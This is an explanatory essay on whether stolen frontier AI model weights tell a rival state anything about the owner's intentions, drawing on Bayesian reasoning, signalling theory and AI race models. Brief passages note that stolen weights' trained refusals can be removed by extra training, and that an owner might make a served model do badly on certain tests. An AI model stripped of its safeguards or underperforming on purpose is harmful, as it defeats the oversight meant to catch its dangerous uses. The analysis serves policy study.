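# Why stolen AI model weights reveal nothing about the victim state's intentions

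## What are model weights, and how do states judge each other's intentions?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The weights of the most capable models, called frontier models, are therefore valuable to the state whose companies own them and worth stealing for that state's rivals.

Stealing an AI model moves an ability from one country to another, but the effect on the two countries' opinions of each other is less obvious. If the United States chose to give China one of its best models, Chinese leaders might conclude that Washington doesn't mean to use its lead in AI to dominate them. If Chinese hackers stole the same model, there would be no American decision to interpret, so Chinese leaders would seem to know no more about American intentions than they did before. Working out whether that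 is right takes some facts about AI security and a few ideas from international relations, where scholars have argued since the 1950s about how a state can tell a cautious rival from a predatory one.

### What a thief gets, and what stays behind

A large language model starts as a network of arithmetic operations on more or less random numbers. Developers feed the network huge quantities of text and repeatedly adjust the numbers until it predicts well what comes next. Further training improves particular skills. The final numbers are the weights, which RAND, an American research institute, describes as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are stored in computer files, so they can be copied exactly.

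Model weights are expensive to make and cheap to use, which is most of the reason to steal them. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, before counting talent and infrastructure. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The gap has, if anything, grown since. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the cost of large training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection of over $1 billion by 2027.

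The developer also cannot monitor a stolen copy that somebody else runs, because the monitoring happens on the developer's own servers. The stolen weights keep the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but Nevo points out that brief extra training can remove them.

The thief still lacks several things, including computing power. Running a few copies for a hacking unit takes little of it, but serving a whole economy takes data centres full of chips. Banerjee argues in a quick forum note that a state like Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. China is better placed, though CNAS describes its shortfall in computing power as large and growing. So a thief could probably use a stolen model for espionage long before it could spread the benefits widely.

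Staff knowledge is harder to copy than a file. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) draws a comparison with the machines that print advanced chips. Stolen designs don't contain the decades of experience that engineers use when such a machine breaks down. Stolen AI files presumably also lack what staff know about why one training run worked and another failed. Lohn adds that as companies write down their know-how for AI agents to use, hackers can steal more of it.

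A thief gets one version of a model, while its owner keeps developing newer ones. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A thief who took Anthropic's best public model that month would already have been behind. How much this matters depends on what the thief wants. Nevo thinks a stolen model's age matters in a long economic or strategic competition, though even there a theft might save the attacker years. It doesn't matter to someone who wants to do one terrible thing and has stolen a model that can do it.

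### Four routes to a rival's model

Besides theft, there are three ways to get another country's AI, and they differ in whether the owner's government had any say.

The clearest case is an approved transfer, in which the government hands over the weights or lets the developer do so. No public example between rivals seems to exist for a frontier model. The closest recorded case concerns access to a model rather than a transfer of its weights. SecurityWeek reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* that OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request. This suggests that a government that can get access withheld could also approve it, and that a rival given access would know that someone in the government had decided to allow it.

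With open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In China the government apparently chose this approach. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that open-weight distribution is a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on Chinese models, backed by state policy and capital. (This is an American committee describing a rival's motives, so its finding is itself an example of the guesswork this subject involves.) Elsewhere the developer often decides alone and the government merely doesn't forbid it. Either way, the weights go to the whole world at once, so their release is poor evidence of an attitude towards any one rival. Release can also serve the interests of those giving the weights away, since Lohn observes that free Chinese models undercut the market for American AI services.

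In distillation, a developer puts questions to one model and trains another on the answers. The second model picks up abilities from the first without anyone touching the first model's weights, so securing those weights doesn't prevent distillation. CNAS lists four uses for the outputs: as fresh training data, as worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, as a filter for cleaning existing data, and as grades for a new model's attempts. Much distillation is ordinary. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept the practice among researchers who aren't trying to build a commercial competitor.

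A rival's companies can also distill a model against its owner's rules, as all three leading American developers accuse Chinese firms of doing. The owner agreed to sell answers, and may have been paid for them, but it didn't agree to the training. The buyer may also have used a false name or a proxy to get the account. Lohn isn't sure that American law prohibits this. The owner's government may have tolerated a market in which such purchases were possible, but it didn't choose the copying. As evidence of that government's intentions, this kind of distillation is much closer to theft than to a gift.

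In weight theft, finally, the rival copies the file itself without the owner's consent, through hacking, a bribed or blackmailed employee, or other espionage. The owner's government did not choose the transfer, unless it expected the theft and allowed it. A transfer of weights is voluntary if the owner's government chose or approved it, and involuntary if the owner did not choose it.

### Has any state stolen a frontier model?

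Leading developers are badly exposed to a determined state. RAND's widely used scale for protecting weights has five security levels. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*), the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below level 3, citing two unnamed people. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from earlier that year, rates the frontier companies about the same.

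Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop hackers who work for governments, as Faisal explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Anthropic disputed the rating, saying RAND had not seen its internal systems. But according to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that state attackers using new zero-days (software flaws that nobody has yet reported) are "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer meets that bar, so the exact level matters little. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists theft prevention among the areas where the company must improve "quickly and dramatically".

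Insiders are a problem even for a company with good software. Nevo asks listeners to imagine a lab that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each one is honest. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not.

Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that China had limited reason to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing because the best models now give an edge in cyber operations. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public, so a foreign government that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it. Three months later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's technology theft, as DiMolfetta reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*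 (2026).

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Lohn's testimony covers smuggled chips, recruited researchers and distilled outputs, but reports no theft of weights. *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google had seen more distillation but no direct attacks on frontier models. There have been near misses. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had been using its models, including Mythos, without permission, though nobody took any weights, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

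The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights, because outsiders would have trouble telling if one had done so recently. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, hackers whom analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor in software that 18,000 organisations installed, then chose more than 200 of them to exploit. By Nevo's account, the hackers had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. Even afterwards, much of what they took stayed unknown to the public, because governments classify details of such breaches and companies play them down.

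### Capabilities, intentions and the security dilemma

A state's capabilities are what it could do with resources such as missiles and AI models, and its intentions are what it would choose to do with them. Outsiders can count missiles, at least roughly, and can test a model if they obtain one, but they can't observe intentions directly because these exist in the minds of a few leaders. Those leaders have good reason to sound peaceful whether or not they are, and they may change their minds or lose office. AI models are also harder to interpret as signs of intent because private companies build them, and a foreign observer may learn little about what a government wants from what a company wants.

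When governments can't determine each other's intentions, they often judge capabilities instead. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a dangerous jump in cyber capabilities. He treated the models' existence in American hands as enough reason for concern. He didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China, as Martin reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026).

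This habit produces what the political scientist John Herz, in 1950, named the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The second state arms in response, the first takes that as proof of hostility, and two countries that both wanted to be left alone end up in an arms race. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1970s, argued that the dilemma is most severe when weapons for defence look like weapons for attack. AI is close to the worst case, because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into other people's computers, and a rival can't tell from the model which the owner intends.

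Theorists simplify the rival's problem by assuming that the owner is either hostile, meaning it would use an AI lead to dominate the rival, or benign, meaning it would not. The owner knows its own type, but the rival can only estimate the probability of each and revise that estimate as it watches the owner. An event should change the estimate only if one type is more likely than the other to cause it. Reassurance means convincing a rival that one does not intend to attack or dominate it. Real governments contain both hawks and doves, and a benign one can turn hostile after an election, but two types are enough to show what makes evidence about intentions good or bad.

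### Signals and indices

Jervis sorted such evidence in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal, in Jervis's sense, is a statement or action whose meaning rests on a shared understanding and which the sender issues to shape what others think. Talk is the obvious case, as when someone selling a used car tells you that it has never given any trouble. A dishonest seller can say this just as easily as an honest one, so you learn almost nothing from it alone.

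An index is evidence that an observer trusts because the person or state being observed didn't choose it for show, or couldn't easily fake it. A fresh puddle of oil under a car for sale is an index, because the seller didn't put it there to persuade you and it is physically connected to the engine's condition. Jervis warned that people can manipulate indices too once they learn which ones others look at, as when a seller who knows that buyers check for oil washes the driveway.

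Some signals deserve more belief than talk does. If the seller offers to pay for every repair in the next two years, you should take notice, because the owner of a bad car would lose money on that promise. This is a costly signal: an action that shows which type someone is because the other type would find it too expensive to copy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a slightly different definition in its work on AI, under which the sender pays a price for failing to make good on a promise or threat. It distinguishes four kinds:

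- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models before using them.
- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, as when a government builds expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later and keep falling due. Continuing checks on how data centres use their chips would be one.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back over time, for instance by investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

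Expense alone doesn't make any of these informative about intentions. The cost has to differ between hostile and benign states. A billion-dollar testing facility is weak evidence of its builder's intentions if a hostile state would willingly have built the same one, since a state bent on domination also wants models that work. CSET also cautions that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may assess their costs differently from governments. A foreign ministry can easily mistake a firm's commercial decision for a deliberate signal.

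### What a rival does when it fears the worst

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain why misjudging another state's intentions could be so dangerous. They adopt two assumptions from those who want the United States to race to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. These are that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this and care above all about survival. On those assumptions, they argue, states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that all hold back and will race only if it believes another will.

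An example with invented payoffs shows how much a rival's choice can depend on its belief about the owner's intentions. Suppose the rival scores 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races while the owner holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the owner races. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the probability that the owner is benign and will hold back. Holding back is worth 3*p* to the rival on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so the rival should hold back if *p* is above one half. If being left behind means permanent domination, the 0 might become −10, and the rival should then hold back only if *p* exceeds 11/12, about 92%. Mild suspicion that would not have justified racing under the first payoffs would now lead the rival to race.

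Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could disable a country's means of nuclear retaliation, a rival that can't keep up might instead attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Waiting wouldn't help, since by assumption nothing would deter the superintelligence's owner afterwards. This argument depends on AI arriving as a sudden leap, which the paper assumes without arguing for it. If military gains come gradually, other states have time to keep rough parity, and the case for striking first is much weaker.

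It also lists espionage, along with military intervention, as a response that a frightened state could justify to itself. A government that orders the theft of a model may well have started with a low *p*.

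## Why does a gift of weights say something about the owner when a theft does not?

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the owner of a frontier model is benign. The rival then obtains the weights, either because the owner offers them or because the rival's own hackers copy them. The file is the same in both cases. Should either event change the rival's estimate?

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability about how evidence should change a belief, gives the answer. It is easiest to use with odds. A 40% chance is the same as odds of 2 to 3 (0.4 against 0.6), and the rule then takes one line:

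posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the rival's odds, before and after the event, that the owner is benign rather than hostile. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the owner is benign, divided by its probability if the owner is hostile.

Suppose a benign owner would offer its weights with probability 0.5 and a hostile one with probability 0.1. (These numbers are invented. The second isn't zero because a hostile owner might make an offer to lull the rival, or might have something better in reserve.) The likelihood ratio of an offer is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, which raises the odds that the owner is benign from 2:3 to 10:3. The rival should now put the chance that the owner is benign at 10/13, or about 77%.

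Now suppose theft succeeds with probability 0.3 against either type of owner. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so the odds stay at 2 to 3 and the belief stays at 40%.

The size of the 0.3 makes no difference. If such thefts succeeded only one time in a hundred, this one would be more surprising, but the ratio would still be 1. The result depends entirely on the assumption that the chance of theft does not depend on the owner's type. That assumption can fail, for instance if hostile states guard their models more closely than benign ones do. But it's a reasonable starting point, because a hacker's success depends largely on software flaws and careless staff, which have no obvious connection with what a government would do with a lead in AI.

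The absence of an offer is also evidence. A benign owner makes no offer with probability 0.5 and a hostile one with probability 0.9, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 5/9 and lowers the rival's probability that the owner is benign from 40% to 27%. If the rival then steals the weights, that probability should stay at 27%.

How much a gift matters depends on what the rival is deciding. With the first set of payoffs in the racing example above, the rival should hold back if it thinks the owner is more likely benign than not. An offer would change its decision, but a theft wouldn't. If falling behind means permanent domination, the rival should hold back only if it is about 92% sure the owner is benign, and even the offer wouldn't make it that sure. Raising its probability from 40% to that level would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16.5.

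### Why a benign owner might be readier to give

So far the gap between 0.5 and 0.1 is just an assumption. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, explained where such a gap could come from, and developed the explanation further in a 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, restate the model with simple payoffs. Two states play two rounds:

1. Each state learns its own type, benign or hostile. About the other it knows only the probability *p* that it is benign.
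2. Both decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect on some preliminary matter.
3. Each sees what the other did and revises *p*.
4. Both decide again, this time for the main stakes, and the game ends.

The payoffs in the last round look like this:

| Outcome for a player | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
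| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The first round uses the same table, with every number multiplied by a weight. A weight of 0.2 means the first round matters a fifth as much as the second.

Benign and hostile states lose the same amount when somebody exploits them. They differ only in what they want to do to a partner who cooperates. A benign state would rather cooperate too, while a hostile state would rather exploit the partner. A hostile state that cooperates therefore gives up a gain that a benign state does not want.

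In the last round no state has a reputation left to protect, so a hostile state always defects. A benign state that cooperates gets 2 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3*p* − 1. If it defects, it averages *p*, so cooperating is better only if *p* is above one half. If *p* is 40%, two benign states would both defect and get nothing, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

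The first round is their chance to raise *p* before that happens. Suppose each state treats first-round cooperation as proof that the other is benign and first-round defection as proof that it's hostile. Starting from 40%, the expected totals over both rounds are:

| Weight of first round | Benign: cooperate first | Benign: defect first | Hostile: cooperate first | Hostile: defect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
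| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 4.0 |

To take one entry, a benign state that cooperates at weight 1 has a 40% chance of meeting another benign state and gaining 2 now and 2 later, and a 60% chance of losing 1 now. Its expected payoff is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0.

At weight 0.2 the concession is too small. A hostile state does much better by cooperating, because it gives up very little and can exploit a trusting partner when the main stakes arrive. But if hostile states cooperate too, no sensible partner would keep treating cooperation as proof of good intentions. At weight 5 the concession is too big, and even a benign state would rather not risk it. The two types act differently only at weight 1, where the benign state cooperates and the hostile one grabs what it can at once, so each partner learns which type it is facing.

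When *p* is below one half, the types separate if the weight lies between 2*p* and 2*p*/(1 − 2*p*). That range is 0.8 to 4 for a rival at 40%, 0.2 to 0.25 for one at 10%, and roughly 0.0200 to 0.0204 for one at 1%. Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a concession of the right size, however little they trust each other initially. That is true in the model, but the range becomes very narrow as *p* falls, and a real government wouldn't know the other side's payoffs to three decimal places.

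For a gesture to show good intentions, trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. "Risks" is a better word than "costs" because a benign state whose partner cooperates comes out ahead even in the first round. Kydd applied the argument to Mikhail Gorbachev, who reassured Western governments at the end of the Cold War partly by pulling back militarily from Europe, which an expansionist Soviet leader would have had good reason to avoid.

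### What goes missing when the rival helps itself

In the model, an offer of weights is a first-round concession by the owner. The owner knows its own type and weighs the risk of the offer before deciding whether to make it. The rival sees the decision and revises *p*. Both then face the main question, such as whether to race for superintelligence.

A theft removes the owner's decision in step 2. The rival gets what a concession would have given it, and the owner loses what a concession would have cost it, perhaps more. But at no point did the owner have to compare 1.0 with 0.4, or 0.6 with 0.8, and the rival could only have learned something from how that comparison came out. When it reaches step 3 it has no new conduct by the owner to look at. It goes into the last round still at 40%, and with these payoffs it defects. (The owner, if it discovers the theft, has seen some conduct by the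 rival, and it isn't the cooperative kind.)

However much the theft hurts the owner, the loss isn't a costly signal, because thieves don't give either type the option of refusing.

The model also shows why the rival would learn little from some gifts. Weights two generations old, which the rival's own companies can already match, are a concession of weight 0.2. Even a hostile owner would hand them over for the goodwill. The owner's best AI model might be a concession of weight 5, because a hostile recipient could use it to attack the owner's power grid. If there is a right size, it's presumably somewhere in between, and it would change every few months as AI models improve.

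The rival also has to recognise the concession. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) distinguishes mistrust, which is doubt about the other side's type or capabilities, from misperception, which is failing to see correctly what the other side did. A gift of weights is easy to misperceive because the recipient can test the model it got but would have trouble telling whether the owner kept a better one back or hid a flaw in the file.

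Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that when two states that want only security meet repeatedly, conflict between them can be fairly likely even as the chance of misreading any single action shrinks towards zero. One misread move can set off a long spell of hostility, particularly when the side that made it doesn't know the other misread it. Kydd, by contrast, had found in a one-shot model that such conflicts should make up a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves.

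### How people respond to concessions

Yoder and Haynes tested the reassurance model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. The software paired subjects at random and told each one whether they were benign or hostile and whether the chance that their partner was benign was one third, one half or two thirds. The subjects then played the two rounds for money. The last round paid $1, $0.67, $0.33 or nothing, which matches the payoffs in the table above on a different scale, and the weight on the first round took six values from 0.2 to 2. Between the rounds, each subject guessed their partner's type and stated how sure they were, earning 50 cents if the guess was correct. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations.

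Yoder and Haynes deliberately made this an easy test. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and weight, the model predicts that two benign players will always cooperate in the last round. If people didn't cooperate even with the payoffs on the screen and the odds stated exactly, there would be little reason to expect governments to.

The mechanism worked in the predicted direction. Benign pairs did best when the first round mattered moderately. When it mattered little, hostile players cooperated often enough that benign players made up less than 60% of first-round cooperators. When it mattered most, the benign share was nearly 85%. If the three trust levels came up equally often, about half of all players were benign, so these shares correspond to likelihood ratios of under 1.5 for a small concession and between 5 and 6 for a large one. The ratio of 5 in the example at the start of this section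 is therefore not unreasonable, at least for students playing for a dollar.

Benign pairs cooperated less than the theory predicted. Across all levels of trust, they cooperated in the last round just over 40% of the time at the best weight. When subjects knew that their partner was probably benign, the figure peaked at 54%. When they knew that their partner was probably hostile, benign pairs failed to cooperate between 60% and 80% of the time, even at middling weights. So initial trust mattered a great deal, contrary to Kydd's conclusion that a lack of it need not prevent cooperation.

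Many subjects were more suspicious than the evidence justified. Benign players defected in 43.4% of the cases where they should have cooperated in the first round, and this lowered their earnings. With high trust and a weight of 0.6, players who cooperated in the first round earned $0.91 on average, while those who defected earned $0.65. The players who wrongly defected also learned less. When the partner cooperated, their trust rose by about 19 percentage points and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 25 points and 79% for players who had cooperated themselves.

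Yoder and Haynes read this as partial support for offensive realism, the theory that states must assume the worst because they can't know each other's intentions. They think the theory is incoherent as an account of what rational states must do, but it did rather well at describing how some people behave. They acknowledge that experienced officials might be better than students at judging intentions. But officials don't have a screen showing them the other side's payoffs, which I expect would make them worse at it.

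Unlike governments, laboratory subjects also have no history with each other. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals most changed the minds of the people who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinions further apart, when the standard theory says they should bring them together. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as real evidence of hostility, but didn't take the withdrawal of even a large part as real evidence of goodwill.

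In terms of Bayes' rule, people disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. Imagine two officials in the rival's government. One starts out 70% confident that the owner is not hostile and accepts that a hostile owner would seldom offer its weights, so the ratio of 5 raises that confidence to 92%. The other starts at 10% and thinks a hostile owner would make the offer with probability 0.4, as a trick, so the ratio is only 1.25 and confidence rises to just 12%. The gap between them has grown from 60 points to 80. Both surveys asked ordinary Americans, so they are only indirect evidence about Chinese or any other leaders, but they suggest that a gift of weights would do least to reassure the officials who most favour racing.

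### When the owner expects to dominate

There is a more basic reason to doubt that a gift reassures, and it applies even if everyone is rational. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the hardest case they consider, everyone is certain that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way on everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that expects one might attack to prevent it.

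Suppose that in that case both types of owner value peace at 10, and a hostile owner adds 50 for the chance to dominate everyone later. Without reassurance, there is a 20% chance that the rival strikes first and the owner loses all of this. Removing the danger is therefore worth 2 to a benign owner (20% of 10) and 12 to a hostile one (20% of 60). If the owner could reassure the rival by burning money, a hostile owner would burn any amount that a benign one would, since it has more to protect. Taken literally, these numbers imply that only a hostile owner would burn between 2 and 12, so burning that much would be a sign of hostility.

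This is Patell and Guest's argument against sunk costs, and they apply similar reasoning to the other kinds of costly signal. Like CSET, they use the four kinds from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. They sort these by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Difficulty if the state expects to dominate |
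|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A dominant state may not care who is angry with it |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A hostile state pays as well and bides its time |
| Installment costs | Later | No | The same as for sunk costs |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can earn the money back | The sum must outweigh the gains from domination |

Reducible costs are the best option. The United States could, for example, keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, agreeing that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But it's hard to name a deposit large enough, because AI that could deliver world domination would probably also make its owner so rich that today's enormous sums would seem small.

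Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A state's behavior under present constraints may be weak evidence of how it will behave once AI has removed them. The reassurance model has the same problem. If the last round is a contest for permanent supremacy, almost any concession a state could make today has a tiny weight by comparison, and hostile states also cooperate when the weight is tiny.

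Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, finds the problem in ordinary power politics. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order, but American observers could see that a hostile China would also have behaved well while it was growing, to avoid provoking containment. Its good behaviour was therefore weak evidence of its intentions, and Washington hedged. Good behaviour by an owner of frontier AI that expects its lead to grow is weak evidence for the same reason.

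The type-shift problem is that a benign government can turn hostile later, possibly because it has gained overwhelming power, whereas signaling models usually fix each state's type at the start. Suppose that after a gift the rival is 77% sure the owner is benign, but thinks there is a 30% chance that a benign owner will have turned hostile by the time it can dominate. The probability that matters, that the owner will still be benign at that point, is then 0.77 × 0.7, or about 54%. Even an honest signal can't remove this doubt, because the owner doesn't know its future intentions either.

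Patell and Guest think reassurance could still work. A real rival would be unsure whether AI can deliver such an advantage, whether the United States will gain it, and whether the United States would then abuse it. The rival might also expect to catch up in time. A modest increase in confidence could then stop it from attacking.

### Does giving away the lead get round the problem?

Unlike burning money, a gift of weights takes away some of the power that the rival fears. Patell and Guest set this possibility aside, defining restraint as declining to use an advantage that one has and treating the preservation of a balance of AI capabilities as a separate strategy. But their objection to sunk costs relies on the gain from domination staying the same whatever the owner gives up, and a gift of weights reduces that gain.

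With the same numbers, a hostile owner that gives nothing has an 80% chance of getting the full 60, which is worth 48. If it gives away a model that halves its prospects of domination, and the rival is reassured, it gets 10 + 25 = 35, so it keeps the model. A benign owner gets 8 by giving nothing and 10 by giving, minus any loss of security from the gift. If that loss is below 2, it gives the model away. The two types now behave differently, which no amount of burnt money could achieve, so the rival learns something from an offer.

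A gift of weights is evidence of the owner's intentions only if it substantially reduces the owner's lead. With these numbers, a hostile owner would willingly give away any model that left it with more than 76% of its prospects. This seriously limits what a gift of weights can show, because the recipient may be as short of chips and know-how as a thief, and just as far behind the owner's newest model. A company that gives away last year's weights when it already has next year's gives up little of its lead, so the gift shows little about its intentions.

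Fear of attack can also make a gift useless as evidence of the owner's intentions. If the chance of a strike were 90% instead of 20%, a hostile owner could expect only 6 if it gave nothing and 10 if it gave up its whole lead, so it would give up the lead. The rival would learn from such an offer only that the owner was frightened, which could be true of either type.

The example assumed that a benign owner would lose less than 2 by giving its weights away. Yoder argues that the best-known ways of reassuring a rival tend to harm honest states too, because they leave the sender more exposed to the receiver and to third parties. On this account, arms control and economic ties are credible only if they favour the receiver, since a hostile state would also sign a deal that favoured itself. Handing over weights favours the receiver, but it also arms a state that may be hostile and could pass the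 file on. Many benign owners would refuse to do this, so a rival would learn very little from a refusal.

Yoder adds that a receiver often can't tell which of the sender's interests lies behind a friendly act. The American committee faced this problem when it interpreted China's free models as an attempt to create global dependence. An owner that gave its weights to one rival would face the same suspicion, but a private gift to a competitor has fewer selfish explanations than free models, which bring their developers customers all over the world.

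A gift of weights protects the recipient better than a promise does if the owner's intentions later change, because a new president can quickly break a promise but can't recall a file from the recipient's servers. But the protection lasts only as long as the model stays useful, so the owner would have to keep giving newer models, and a government that had turned hostile would stop.

Theft and gift have only their effect on power in common. Suppose a hostile owner could do 100 units of damage to the rival before the transfer and 50 afterwards. If the rival initially puts the chance that the owner is benign at 40%, its expected loss starts at 60. A theft halves the possible damage but doesn't change the rival's belief, so the expected loss falls to 30. A gift of the same file halves the damage and also raises the believed chance that the owner is benign to 77%, so the expected loss falls to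 about 12.

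## What can a thief still learn from stolen weights?

So far we have assumed that the thief is a state that never examines the weights it steals. A real one would run the model, test it on hard problems and compare the results with the owner's public claims. It would also know how hard the weights had been to steal. Any of this could change the thief's opinion of the owner's intentions, but only if what a thief finds tends to differ between benign and hostile owners.

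### Testing the stolen copy

A thief learns most about what the model can do, which is much easier to find out than how its developers trained it. The thief can remove the refusals, run tests that the owner would have blocked, and repeat them as often as available chips allow, without being monitored. As Banerjee points out, weights reveal a model's architecture (how its developers laid out the network) but little about how they trained it. If they trained it on the company's internal documents, though, the thief can prompt the model for information from those documents.

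An owner that wanted to be open could instead let the rival use its best model over the internet. But the rival couldn't be sure that it was getting the best model, or that the owner hadn't made the model do badly on certain tests. A thief with a copy of the weights can address the second doubt by retraining the model to perform as well as it can. Like a rival that was given the weights, though, the thief still can't be sure it has the best model, because the hackers may have missed a better one on another server.

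Some people in AI safety have argued that theft could therefore calm a race. Suppose two states have equally good models, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be a disaster, each spends more on AI as insurance, sees the other doing the same, and spends more again. If both could inspect the other's best model, they would see that they were level and lose much of their reason for the extra spending. Some also argue that a state has less reason to rush to build a model that its rivals will copy almost immediately, though even they think this argument is weaker.

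Critics of the analogy between stealing weights and counting nuclear warheads object that an inspector doesn't go home with a set of the warheads, whereas a thief can use the stolen model. Suppose a model can automate 90% of AI research, and its owner needs eight more months at full speed to reach superintelligence. A rival with a fifth of the computing power steals the model. The owner can't see into the rival's laboratories and thinks the rival might now reach superintelligence in as little as five months. Without the theft, the rival would have needed at least 12 months just to build a similar model, so the owner could have counted on 17 months and spent some of them on safety tests and negotiations. The rival has learned what the owner's model can do, but the owner now has a more urgent need to know how close the rival is to superintelligence.

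### When does knowing a rival's strength make a race safer?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied how this kind of knowledge affects the risk of an accident. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous technology. State *i* has a research capability *x*ᵢ, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and it chooses a level of safety *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *k*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ. It beats state *j* with probability

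exp(*m k*ᵢ) / [exp(*m k*ᵢ) + exp(*m k*ⱼ)]

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. When *m* is 0, the winner is random, and when it is very large, the slightest lead is enough to win. The winner uses the technology, which causes a disaster for both states with probability 1 − *s*. A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *η* if the other state wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *η*, measures how much a state minds losing.

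The three authors compare worlds where states don't know even their own capability, where each knows only its own, and where each also knows its rival's. They note that the last could describe a world where espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. Knowing a rival's capability has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, which lets the leader be careful, while states that discover they are level both cut corners to get ahead. In a simulation with a maximum capability of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, mutual knowledge was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

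Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40. On their account, accurate information would have prevented a needless build-up. But most of the build-up came after Washington learned the truth in 1961, as the US arsenal grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

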